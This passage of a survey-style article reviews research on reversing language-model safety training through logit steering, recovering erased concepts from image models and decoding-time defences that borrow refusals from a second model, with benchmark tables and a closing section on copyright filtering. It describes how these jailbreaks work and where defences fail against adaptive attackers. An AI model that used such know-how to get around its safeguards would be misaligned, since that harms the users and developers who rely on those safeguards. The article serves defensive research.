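| Llama-2 pair | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral pair | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca pair | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

According to the paper's summary, the attack doubles the harmfulness of base models; by these averages, it multiplied the rate by 1.6 to 2.1. Part of the increase is also unrelated to safety training, because harm still rose when the researchers replaced the safety-trained model with the base model under a benign instruction (third column). The safety-trained model accounts for the remaining 6 to 10 percentage points.

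In a controlled experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether safer models are more dangerous to reverse. They trained a series of models from the same base with increasingly strong safety training, then reversed each one. For comparison, they also trained models directly to be harmful. Over most of the range, safer models had more harmful reversals, and these reversals were more harmful than the models trained for harm. This pattern broke down at the strongest level of safety training, where the reversals tended to give brief replies with limited potential for harm and were far less harmful than the models trained for harm, although weaker steering still had an effect. The evidence for the "backfire" in the paper's subtitle comes from one dataset and a learned measure of safety.

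*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a parallel in ordinary fine-tuning. Among open models trained on insecure code, those that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. The study offers only loose support because it didn't combine models and because a model that starts with a high score has more room to fall.

### Recovering removed concepts from image models

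Some developers try to make image generators safer by editing the model's weights so that it can no longer draw a particular concept, such as nudity or a copyrighted character. In *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, Petsiuk and Saenko (2024) recovered such concepts by combining the guidance from several prompts, using only the edited model's predictions.

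The attack relies on guidance being roughly additive. The guidance for "sports car", for instance, is close to the guidance for "car" plus that for "fast". An edit aimed at one concept changes the guidance there but has less effect on distant prompts. Petsiuk and Saenko describe the edited guidance for a concept $c$ as

$$g_{\text{edited}}(c)=\lambda(c)\,y_0+(1-\lambda(c))\,g(c)$$

Here $g(c)$ is the original guidance and $y_0$ is the developer's chosen replacement. $\lambda(c)$ is close to 1 at the removed concept and falls towards 0 for prompts further from it. Prompts far enough away still carry information about the concept, and adding and subtracting their guidance can roughly reconstruct what the edit removed.

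The researchers attacked versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that had been edited with four published methods to remove particular concepts. For nudity, they used 95 prompts and counted the images in which a detector found nudity. The edits greatly reduced this count under normal use, but combined guidance raised it again, in some cases above the unedited model's count. The attacks also produced removed objects and characters, such as zebras, golf balls and Snoopy, much more often than normal use of the edited models did.

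Stronger edits resisted the attacks better. Doubling the length of one editing procedure weakened the attacks without stopping them. Two other methods suppressed objects more thoroughly, but seemingly reduced the quality and variety of pictures of other things. Petsiuk and Saenko conclude that a robust edit would have to change the model's guidance everywhere, not just near the target, and that high-risk uses still need a filter on the finished image. A filter helps only if the attacker doesn't control it. The attack doesn't require access to the model's weights, only a service that lets users combine prompts, and the company running that service could filter the images.

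### Making refusals last

The most direct response to shallow safety training is to teach a language model to refuse even partway through an answer. Qi and colleagues trained the 7B Llama-2 chat model on texts that begin as harmful answers and then break off into a refusal. When 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the trained model continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. On AdvBench, the success rate of an attack that searches for a disruptive string to add to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model lost little usefulness, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8%.

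These attacks interfere only with the request or the opening of the answer. Steering can interfere at every token, including those where a late refusal would begin. *Strategic Deflection* (Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues, 2025) tested this harder case with an attack that forces an agreeable opening and then penalises refusal words throughout the answer. The attack succeeded against the ordinary Llama-2 chat model 92.6% of the time. Training the model to refuse later in an answer reduced this only to 59.4%.

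Their own defence trains the model to answer a related but harmless question. Asked how to steal from a museum, the model might describe how museums protect their collections. Such an answer contains no refusal for the attacker to suppress. The defence lowered the attack's success to 34.9% on Llama-2, 8.5% on a 3B Llama-3.2 model and 13.1% on a Mistral model. Steering with an unsafe small model would probably be harder to counter, because the steering difference can directly favour harmful content over harmless content, which a penalty on refusal words cannot do.

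*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) deepened safety training by changing the order of the training material. The average reduction in log-probability between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This made a typical token there about 8,000 times less likely than in the unaligned model, compared with 27 times before. The change should help against weak-to-strong jailbreaking, because the attacker then needs a large steering difference deep in the answer, where a pair of small models with shallow safety training provides little. It may not help against an attacker who also has the base model, because the difference between the base and safety-trained versions grows at the same positions.

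Other defences try to make refusal depend on more than the opening of a reply. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) randomly disables the model's internal refusal signal during training so that its safety depends on more than that signal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupts a reply to reinsert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. This makes the model more likely to refuse because its internal state at that marker clearly indicates whether the text so far is harmful. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes shallow safety training as the norm. Its model writes an assessment of the request and commits to a decision before replying, and the effect of training is spread over that assessment. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so an attacker who controls the tokens could still target it.

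The concentration of safety in the first tokens can also give a defender early warning. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tracked whether a model's logits favoured words of agreement or refusal during three kinds of prompt attack on four open models. Averaged over the first five tokens, this measure ranked a successful attack above a failed one 77% of the time. A rule that stopped suspicious replies early cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on plain harmless questions, but it made no difference to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The method needs access to all the logits or those of selected words, and Park and colleagues did not test it on combined models.

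### What the attacks add for someone with the weights

Zhou and colleagues concluded that people should reconsider the open release of language models, even safety-trained ones. Their attack supports this conclusion only to the extent that it gives attackers something they don't already get from having the weights.

An attacker with the weights can retrain the model. Qi and colleagues raised the 7B Llama-2 chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Training the model to refuse later in the answer made it somewhat more durable but still vulnerable to deliberate retraining. They also found a training objective that protects the first tokens and kept the rate at 4.6% after a similar attack. A company can use this objective to protect its fine-tuning service, but it can't protect a downloaded model, because the attacker chooses how to train it.

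Steering produces roughly the same result as retraining. When Zhao and colleagues retrained three 13B models directly, compliance on AdvBench was 93.7% to 97.9%, against 99.2% to 100% for steering. The harm scores were also close, except for Baichuan2, where steering scored noticeably higher. Steering's main advantage is that the attacker trains only a small model. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a 7B pair adds about 20% to the computation of running a 70B model. However, most of the hardware is still needed to run the large model, and some retraining methods need less computation than full retraining. One is LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The 70B model that refused mathematics was trained this way.

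Reversing a released pair requires no training, which makes it easier for unskilled attackers. But anyone who can do it also has the base model, which never learned to refuse. Withholding the safety-trained version would remove the 6 to 10 points it contributed in Zhou and colleagues' tests, but would leave the public with only the less safe model. Withholding the base model would block this particular reversal but not retraining. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that retraining makes a model behave much like the base model again. Qwen models misaligned by narrow fine-tuning assigned probabilities to harmful text that were very similar to the base model's.

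These attacks therefore add little to the case against open release. The stronger argument is that people with the weights can undo safety training in several ways, and what they gain depends on the large model's knowledge. A developer deciding whether to publish a model learns more from testing it with its refusals removed than from counting how often it refuses.

For models that companies run themselves, the choice of what to expose matters more. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) notes that attacks of this type depend on access to probabilities and may weaken without it. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested closed models, and many commercial interfaces now return too few probabilities for the exact calculation.

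## Borrowing refusals from a second model

The arithmetic that attackers use to remove refusals can also add them. An operator takes a model that complies too readily and combines its outputs with those of a second model that refuses harmful requests. Companies may need this because fine-tuning a model on medical, financial or mathematical material can weaken its refusals, even if the material is harmless. They could retrain the fine-tuned model for safety, but the next round of fine-tuning may undo that. Adding a second model doesn't change the first model's weights, and the operator can adjust the second model's influence at any time.

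Most of these methods combine the models only for the first few tokens, where safety training has most of its effect. Their main drawback is over-refusal, because the second model is also used in harmless conversations and may refuse requests that the first model would rightly have answered.

### A safer copy of the same model

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that when a jailbreak makes the open chat model Vicuna begin with "Sure", words that could open a refusal, such as "Sorry", are still among its most probable tokens. Raising their probabilities could make them the most probable again.

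The second model is a copy of the original with extra safety training. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests, had the original model answer each twice, and kept the answers that GPT-4 classed as refusals. Training the copy on these refusals, at most 72 in total, took less than a minute. Because the copy learns from the original model's own refusals, the two models still tend to rank the same tokens highly.

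For each of the first two tokens of a reply, the software then does the following:

1. It takes the most probable tokens from each model and lengthens both lists until they have at least five tokens in common. Only these shared tokens are candidates.
2. It scores each candidate from its probability $p(x)$ in the original model and $q(x)$ in the safer copy.
3. It normalises the scores and chooses a token.

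From the third token on, the original model writes alone. The score is

$$s(x)=p(x)+\alpha\,\bigl(q(x)-p(x)\bigr)$$

When α is between 0 and 1, the score is a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, with weight α on the copy's. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which extrapolates well beyond the copy's prediction. Suppose an attack leads the original model to give "Sure" 95% and "Sorry" 5%, while the copy, which the attack affects less, gives them 60% and 40%. The scores are −0.10 for "Sure" and 1.10 for "Sorry", so the reply begins with a refusal even though both models give "Sure" the higher probability. With only these two words to choose from, "Sorry" scores higher whenever the copy gives "Sure" less than 80%.

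A rule this sensitive would cause many needless refusals without the list of shared candidates. On a harmless question, the original model usually ranks refusals low, so they seldom become candidates. This probably explains why the copy alone scored only 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary helpfulness, while the combination scored 6.63, close to the original Vicuna's 6.70. The combination also resisted attacks better than the copy did. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 18% of the time against the copy and 4% against the combination.

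The table compares Vicuna with Dolphin, an uncensored model. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases.

| Successful attacks in % | Vicuna alone | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Dolphin alone | Dolphin with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptive string found by search (GCG) | 100 | 4 | 96 | 24 |
| Readable prompt evolved by a program (AutoDAN) | 88 | 0 | 98 | 40 |
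| Request rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 88 | 4 | 82 | 64 |
| Request nested in layers of fiction (DeepInception) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Semi-automatically written prompts (SAP30) | 83 | 9 | 89 | 65 |
| Templates collected online | 40 | 5 | 89 | 44 |

The defence worked far less well on Dolphin, and the first three figures in the last column may overstate its success there because they come from attack prompts written for Llama-2. A likely reason for the weaker result is the shared list, which can exclude the refusal tokens the operator wants if the original model seldom ranks them highly. SafeDecoding therefore suits a model that still has some safety training but is being attacked with prompts that bypass it.

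SafeDecoding's effect on performance in ordinary tasks varies from test to test. Xu and colleagues measured a loss of 1% on MT-Bench for Vicuna and 5% for Llama-2, and the method added only 3% to 7% to the time per token. When *SafeInt* (2025) compared defences on Vicuna, SafeDecoding lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.21 to 4.84, a loss of 7%. In a later comparison, Llama-3 lost 12% and Qwen2.5 lost almost nothing.

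### Translating between vocabularies

SafeDecoding needs two models with the same vocabulary, and a company that has fine-tuned a specialist model may have no safe model from the same family. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (June 2026) designed AlignBeam for this situation. They used one small safety-trained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, as the second model for five larger ones. Three were specialists in medicine, finance and mathematics, and two were general base models.

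At each combined step, AlignBeam takes the second model's 50 most probable tokens, converts each to text, and runs that text through the specialist's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, AlignBeam mixes the two models' probabilities for it, giving the second model a weight α that is normally 0.5. If the specialist needs several tokens for the same text, the default version drops the candidate. This happens to about 12% of the second model's tokens when the models come from different families. AlignBeam then normalises the remaining scores.

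The specialist cannot add a token that is missing from the translated list, as it could in an ordinary mixture. If the models disagree about which of two listed tokens is more likely, equal weights favor the model with the larger gap between their probabilities. For example, if the specialist gives "Sure" 70% and "Sorry" 20%, and the second model gives them 5% and 75%, the average scores are 37.5% and 47.5%, so "Sorry" ranks first.

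AlignBeam then picks the three highest-scoring first tokens and starts a draft with each. It extends every draft to six tokens, always adding the token with the highest combined score, and the specialist finishes the drafts alone. If a draft already opens with a refusal, the software cuts it off soon afterwards, because base models tend to ramble once they have refused. The same Qwen model that supplies the refusals then rates each draft for harm on a scale from 1 to 5, and the user receives the one with the lowest rating.

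### More refusals, with one exception

Chawla and colleagues measured refusals by searching each reply for 22 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". They also used each benchmark's own automatic judge to classify whether a reply was harmful. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Harmful requests, in % | Refused before | Refused with AlignBeam | Judged safe before | Judged safe with AlignBeam |
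|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 38.1 | 91.5 | 66.5 | 97.2 |
| HarmBench, standard | 25.9 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 89.2 |
| HarmBench, contextual | 19.0 | 72.3 | 55.1 | 85.5 |
| Sorry-Bench | 27.4 | 59.7 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 19.5 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 31.4 |

The increase in refusals seems to overstate the gain in safety, although Chawla and colleagues call it a lower bound. By their own judges' ratings, refusals on AdvBench rose by 53 points but safe replies by only 31, and on standard HarmBench the increases were 50 and 35 points. The increases differ because the models often answered with incoherent text before AlignBeam was added, and such text is harmless but isn't a refusal. Replacing it with a clear refusal helps the user but improves safety only a little.

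WildJailbreak hides harmful requests inside longer, innocent-looking ones, and AlignBeam barely helped against it. The refusal rate rose by 2 to 6 percentage points for four of the models and fell from 42.7% to 33.2% for the finance model. Chawla and colleagues attribute the fall to polite refusals that the 22 phrases miss, but the judge's figure for that model also fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.4%.

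They attribute the weak result to the short stretch of combined text, since a disguised request may lead to harm only later in the reply. This can't be the whole reason, because the mathematics model had 20 combined tokens instead of six and its refusals still rose by only 3.5 points. A simpler explanation is that the second model also fails to recognize the disguised request as harmful, so it doesn't refuse either. Results for two models that already had safety training support this, since the second model seems to have made these more careful models less likely to refuse. Adding AlignBeam to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its share of safe replies on WildJailbreak from 62.2% to 52.0%. For a version of that model fine-tuned on wealth management, the share fell from 81.4% to 62.9%.

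### The price in harmless requests

On Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, refusals of XSTest prompts rose from 5.6% to 40.0%, though a separate run with the same main settings gave only 24.4%. XSTest consists largely of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and Chawla and colleagues report the 40.0% as over-refusal. But they also describe the 450 prompts as a mix of ones a model should answer and ones it should refuse, so part of the increase may be correct. Results are easier to interpret on two sets that contain only harmless prompts. Refusals rose from 11.0% to 22.3% on OR-Bench-Hard and from 10.0% to 26.0% on the harmless half of JailbreakBench.

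Simpler defences achieve much the same. The table compares them on Llama-3.1-8B, using the count of refusal phrases.

| Refusals in % | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench, standard (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 |
| Instruction to be safe | 15.6 | 10.2 | 14.7 |
| Fixed refusal at the start of every reply | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 |
| LlamaGuard, a separate filter, checking the request | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.5 |
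| AlignBeam with an untuned second model | 69.4 | 52.1 | 25.4 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 |

The most awkward comparison for AlignBeam is with a fixed refusal, where the software starts every reply with "I cannot comply with that request because" and lets the model continue. This produced more refusals than AlignBeam on both harmful sets and almost the same number on the harmless one, and took about half as long. The opening contains one of the 22 phrases, so the counts presumably cover only what the model wrote after it. In practice, a user with a harmless question would still see a refusal first, followed by an answer if the model recovered. AlignBeam avoids that, but on these figures it was barely better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

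LlamaGuard caught more harmful requests than AlignBeam but also blocked more harmless ones. An operator who worries more about missing attacks than about annoying customers would have reason to prefer it.

On ordinary tasks, accuracy fell by 0.4 points in both tests, from 77.0% to 76.6% in school mathematics and from 13.1% to 12.7% on medical exam questions. Guessing would usually score above 13% on multiple-choice questions, so the medical test could hardly have shown a loss. Both tests also used milder settings, with a single draft, no judge and a more permissive instruction for the second model. Nobody has reported how well the specialist models perform their tasks at the settings that produced the high refusal rates. At those settings, replies took 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as without a defence.

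### Refusals and mistakes arrive together

Chawla and colleagues varied the number of combined tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, with α raised to 0.85. When the second model only helped to choose the three openings, the refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 17.5% to 30.4%. It reached 92.7% with three combined tokens and 97.3% with 20. Combining more tokens also increased refusals of harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts, from 14.7% with openings only to 22.7% with three tokens and 32.4% with 20.

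Changing α gave a slightly better trade-off. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the combination's refusals on AdvBench from 41.2% to 94.4%, while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose only from 17.8% to 20.2%. Raising α above 0.5 could add few further refusals on AdvBench.

To test how much the second model's safety training mattered, the team replaced it with the untuned version of the same Qwen model. AdvBench refusals fell from 94.4% to 69.4%, still far above the 17.5% that Llama managed alone. Chawla and colleagues credit the remaining gain to the search over several drafts, but this seems inconsistent with their depth test, in which choosing the openings achieved a refusal rate of only 30.4%. The untuned model may well have supplied refusals of its own. Some Qwen base models refuse readily; in the same study, Qwen3-8B-Base refused 91.9% of AdvBench requests on its own. The second model also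 normally received a short safety instruction, and removing this from the safety-trained version lowered HarmBench refusals from 80.2% to 66.5%.

The judge contributed little to the refusals. Removing it raised the refusal rate to 97.9% on AdvBench, but also from 40.0% to 46.4% on XSTest.

The clearest evidence that a second model passes on its mistakes comes from varying its size. Chawla and colleagues combined the 7B base version of Qwen2.5 with safety-trained versions of two sizes. With the 7B safety-trained version, the combined system refused 94.6% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.1% of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. With the 0.5B version, it refused 70.7% and 62.8%, so it missed more harmful requests and blocked more harmless ones. A small model takes little compute to run alongside a large one, but the whole system then relies on its judgement of which requests are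 dangerous.

The combined model also picks up the second model's style of refusal. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the second model, the judge rated 99.6% of AdvBench replies safe, while the phrase count found refusals in only 7.1%. The phrase list includes "I cannot" but not "I can't". The count could miss needless refusals in the same way, so this pair's low XSTest figure, 7.1%, is not good evidence that it refuses fewer harmless requests.

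### Refusing and then complying

Borrowing only the opening of a refusal works if the first model can continue the refusal itself. The mathematics specialist, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, often could not. After six combined tokens it had written the start of a refusal, but it then gave the harmful answer. Its training had taught it to work through whatever the user asked and had included no examples of what should follow "I cannot help with that".

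Chawla and colleagues extended the combined stretch to 20 tokens for this model, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The phrase count records such a reply as a refusal, so the judge's verdict is the better guide here. By the judge's verdict, safe replies on AdvBench rose from 46.9% to 91.3%. Keeping the first fragment of an untranslatable token that the specialist splits, instead of dropping the token, also helped, raising the model's AdvBench refusals from 80.6% to 93.8%.

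SafeDecoding has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues found that the model first refused and then agreed in 31 of 250 replies. They call such replies rare, but 12% is a substantial share for a defence that acts only on the first two tokens.

### Deciding when to listen

A fixed rule gives the second model the same influence over every request. Several methods try to reserve that influence for moments when it is likely to help. *SafeInfer* (2024) first shifts the model's internal state in a safer direction, then combines next-token distributions as the model writes. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (Banerjee, 2025) reports tests of one SafeInfer setting in which successful attacks and over-refusal were both lowest at about the same middle value, so better protection need not always mean more needless refusals.

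*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests before the reply begins. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to estimate how harmful each request is. Clearly harmful requests receive a standard refusal. Those that seem clearly harmless go to a safety-trained copy of the model, which answers alone. The original model and the copy answer together only when the classification is uncertain.

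For these uncertain requests, the software compares the two models at every token. It lengthens their lists of probable tokens until they share a set number, and then computes the cosine similarity of their probabilities on the shared tokens:

$$\cos(p,q)=\frac{\sum_x p(x)\,q(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x p(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x q(x)^2}}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two sets of probabilities are proportional and 0 when no token has a positive probability in both. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the software uses the copy's most probable token. Otherwise it samples from a mixture. If the original gives "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the copy gives them 5%, 75% and 20%, the similarity is 0.36. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would begin the reply with the copy's most probable token, "Sorry".

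The copy's training matters as much as the rule. Fang and colleagues trained the copy to break off harmful answers, as Qi and colleagues had done, and added harmless examples to keep it helpful. They tested attacks that supply the first tokens of a harmful answer. When given 20 tokens, Llama-3-8B continued the harmful answer 79% of the time without a defence, more than 80% with SafeDecoding and 5.5% with SafeThinker. SafeDecoding's second model learned to refuse at the start of a reply, which is probably why it didn't help once a harmful answer had begun.

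However, the copy resisted these attacks better alone than when combined with the original model, with a success rate of 0.6% for the attacks. The full system did better against requests nested in fiction, which succeeded 6.6% of the time against the copy alone and never against the combination. The full system also kept more of Llama-3's helpfulness than SafeDecoding did, with an MT-Bench score of 6.39 against 5.80, compared with 6.56 for the undefended model. On Qwen2.5, SafeDecoding scored higher, at 7.01 against 6.92.

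### When the expert is unsure

Handing control to the second model whenever the two models disagree assumes that the second model's choice is better. *CoGATE* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it isn't, using models that write computer code. The second model is small and trained to avoid security flaws, and the aim is to produce code that works and is secure.

They began with CoSec+, an earlier method in which the small expert proposes each token. Let $S(x)$ be the expert's probability for its proposal and $B(x)$ the main model's. CoSec+ accepts the proposal if

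$$\frac{B(x)}{S(x)}>0.3$$

and otherwise samples a token from the main model. The rule is meant to reject proposals that the main model finds very unlikely, but it also favours an expert that is guessing. Suppose the main model gives a token 3%. If the expert is 90% sure of it, the ratio is 0.03 and CoSec+ rejects it. If the expert gives it only 5%, the ratio is 0.6 and CoSec+ accepts it.

In the extreme case, the expert spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens. Its proposal is then a random token, and CoSec+ accepts it if the main model gives it a probability above 0.0006%. This does little harm when the main model is confident, because few tokens exceed even that threshold, but when both models are unsure, the method can insert random tokens into the program.

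CoGate adds a check before the proposal. It lets the expert take part only if its highest probability for any token exceeds a threshold. A second version uses the entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly the expert spreads its probability over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary:

$$c=1-\frac{H(S)}{\log V}$$

This number is 0 for an even spread and 1 for complete certainty. If the expert fails the check, the main model chooses the token alone.

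Hu and colleagues tested six models on CWEval, where a program counts only if it works and avoids a particular security flaw. The expert had not seen these flaws in training. With ten attempts per task, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B had a success rate of 41.0% on its own. Adding a 1.5B expert raised this to 44.2% with CoSec+, 49.4% with the check on the highest probability and 56.8% with the entropy check. Fine-tuning the main model directly for security gave 43.0%. The other models gained less over CoSec+ with the entropy check, about 2 to 8 points.

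One exception was a separate set of familiar security flaws, on which the entropy check lowered StarCoder-1B's share of secure programs from 40.9% to 37.7%, while CoSec+ raised it to 56.4%. Hu and colleagues chose each threshold to maximise the CWEval score on held-out tasks, which favours that benchmark. For one pair of models, they traced the effect of single tokens and found that thresholds of about 0.5 to 0.7 worked best. At 0.1 the expert did more harm than good, and above 0.9 it had almost no influence.

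CoGate and SafeThinker can handle the same disagreement between models in opposite ways. When the main model is confident and the expert spreads its probability evenly, their distributions differ greatly, so SafeThinker's rule may give the expert control where CoGate would ignore it. A system could require the expert to be both different from the main model and confident, but nobody seems to have tested the two checks together.

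### Choosing the answer least like the base model

A second model can also serve as an example of what to avoid. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studied small models trained to reason about safety on the written reasoning of larger ones. The trained models still gave some harmful answers, but asking again often produced a safe one. The harmful answers tended to resemble what the model would have written before this training.

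They therefore had the trained model write eight answers to each request. They ran each answer through both the trained model and its earlier version, and compared the two models' internal states at the last token, again by cosine similarity. The system returned the answer with the lowest similarity. This method needs no separate judge of harm, but it requires access to both models' internal states.

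Across 42 combinations of larger and smaller models, this cut the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28% on a collection of jailbreak prompts called DAN, 31% on WildJailbreak and 35% on StrongREJECT. These are relative reductions, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 34% on WildJailbreak. The method also lowered the models' scores by 8% in school mathematics and 11% on a general-knowledge exam, which is more than the "minimal" loss the paper's summary mentions. Comparing next-token distributions by KL divergence instead gave smaller safety gains and lowered scores on the same two tests by 30% and 36%.

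The method seems to depend on how the model learned to be safe. With ordinary instruction-tuned models, successful attacks changed by between −2% and +1%. An answer's distance from the base model is a useful sign only if safety training is the main difference between the two models.

### Attackers who know the defence

The attacks in most of these tests were not designed to defeat the combination. Xu and colleagues prepared their attack prompts for each model. They suggested choosing α and the number of combined tokens at random if attackers began to target SafeDecoding itself, but left this for later work. Chawla and colleagues state that they did not test AlignBeam against attacks designed to get around it or against multi-turn conversations.

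The results already show three weaknesses that such an attacker could exploit without knowing α. Supplying the start of an answer defeated SafeDecoding on Llama-3, disguised requests got past AlignBeam, and both defences leave the rest of the reply to a model that may turn a refusal into an answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang did run PAIR, an attack that adjusts its requests in response to the replies it receives. It succeeded 68% of the time against a 1B Llama model trained to reason about safety, and 66% of the time when the system also chose among eight answers. For a 7B Qwen model, the rate was 18% with or without this choice. Choosing among answers did not weaken the trained models, but it added almost no protection against an attacker who could keep trying.

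The strongest result against attackers who know the defence comes from *SafeInt*, which changes a single model's internal representations instead of combining models. In its tests, two automated attacks optimised their prompts directly against the defended Vicuna and succeeded in at most 6% of cases, as judged by GPT. The same test would be straightforward to run on SafeDecoding and AlignBeam, since an attacker who has both models can compute the combined probabilities and search for prompts that keep "Sure" the most probable token.

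## Filtering out what only one model has learned

A second model can make a system safer even if it has never learned to refuse anything, as long as it hasn't learned what the first model should not repeat. Language models memorise parts of their training text. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, can reproduce the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from its opening words (Vijayavallabh, 2026, *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*). Models can also memorise a stranger's phone number or a planted trigger, which is a prompt that an attacker has taught the model to answer in a particular way by adding examples to its training data.

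A model that has not seen a particular passage in training would almost never produce it by chance. Two models trained on different data therefore assign similar probabilities to ordinary English but very different probabilities to a passage that only one of them has memorised. Multiplying the two models' probabilities, or taking the smaller one, keeps the ordinary English and suppresses the passage, while a mixture, which averages the probabilities, only makes the passage less frequent.

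### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a definition. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The definition therefore compares a model with one that never had access. For each protected work $C$, let $\text{safe}_C$ be a model trained without it. A model $p$ is $k$-near access-free if, for every prompt $x$, every work $C$ and every output $y$,

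$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

With $k=3$, no output is more than eight times as probable as it would be from a model without access to the work. The same limit holds for any group of outputs, such as all close imitations of $C$. A model without access is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long text, so even eight times that probability is tiny. A weaker version of the definition limits only the KL divergence between the two models, which is an average, so a rare output can exceed the limit by a wide margin.

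Their algorithm, CP-Δ, builds such a model in three steps:

1. Split the training data in two, so that each protected work appears in only one part.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give every output the minimum or the geometric mean of its two probabilities, and normalise.

For any given work, one of the two models was not trained on it and can serve as the safe model. If the models are combined by taking the minimum of their probabilities, $k$ is at most $\log_2(1/Z)$, where $Z$ is the overlap between the two models.

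In an example adapted from Vyas and colleagues, each of two models recites its own memorised work half the time and otherwise writes ordinary text that both have learned. Each model would produce the other's memorised work by accident once in a trillion attempts.

| Probability | Work 1 | Work 2 | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | 1 in a trillion | 50% |
| Model 2 | 1 in a trillion | 50% | 50% |
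| Mixture | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 1.4 in a million | 1.4 in a million | almost 100% |
| Minimum | 2 in a trillion | 2 in a trillion | almost 100% |

The overlap is one half, so $k$ is 1 and the minimum at most doubles any output's probability. The geometric mean also nearly always produces ordinary text, but it reproduces work 1 about 1.4 million times as often as model 2 would. Its guarantee permits this because it covers only the average.

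If a work appears in up to $m$ training examples, the developer must split the training data into $m+1$ parts so that at least one part lacks it. In small tests, Vyas and colleagues found little loss of quality. Two language models with 350 million parameters each predicted text slightly better when combined token by token than they did alone. For images, a related method draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects any picture that is far more probable under that model than under either of two models trained on half the data each. It rejected 3.5% of pictures, and none of 2,000 accepted pictures copied the two images that the researchers had planted in the training data.

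### What the guarantee leaves out

Near access-freeness applies only to outputs. The models' weights may still contain whole books, and the definition does not settle whether training on them was lawful. Vyas and colleagues point out that it does not protect privacy either. A few leaked bits are unlikely to infringe a copyright but can reveal a medical diagnosis.

A more serious gap is that $k$ can change with the prompt. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that CP-Δ can return a protected work word for word. Suppose a prompt describes the ideas in work 1 so closely that model 1 gives the work's exact text a probability of 100%, while model 2 gives it one chance in a trillion. That text is then the only output with a nonzero probability under both models, so normalisation raises its probability to 100%. The theorem still holds, because an overlap of one in a trillion makes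 $k$ about 40, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. Model 1 determines the output here as a hostile member would, and abstaining at low overlap would again prevent this.

Keeping $k$ small for every prompt does not solve the problem either, because each answer can leak up to $k$ bits and a user can ask many questions. Cohen constructed models that satisfy the definition for any $k$ above zero but still let a user who asks enough questions reconstruct the entire training set. Cohen designed these models to fail, and accepts that the definition may give useful protection in many natural settings.

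### Keeping score along the text

For practical use, Vyas and colleagues suggested applying CP-Δ to each token. As in the physicist example, this discards the record of earlier disagreement, and much of the protection with it. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, restored that record. Their method, CP-Fuse, chooses the next-token distribution $p^*$ that makes the larger of these two numbers as small as possible:

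$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_i)+\log\frac{p(\text{text so far})}{p_i(\text{text so far})},\qquad i=1,2$$

Here $p_i$ is model $i$ and $p$ is the combination. The solution is a product of experts whose weights change at every token. If model 1 gives the text so far a much higher probability than model 2 does, weight shifts to model 2 until the two models' expected log-probabilities for the text are equal, or until model 2 has all the weight. If only one model has memorised a passage, reciting it quickly makes the two log-probabilities unequal, so weight shifts to the other model.

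The researchers tested the method on deliberately overtrained models, each trained for 50 passes over 3,000 examples. They prompted the models with the beginnings of training examples and measured the exact matches in the worst 5% of outputs. The table shows the average results for the two halves of the data.

| Average exact match, in characters | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
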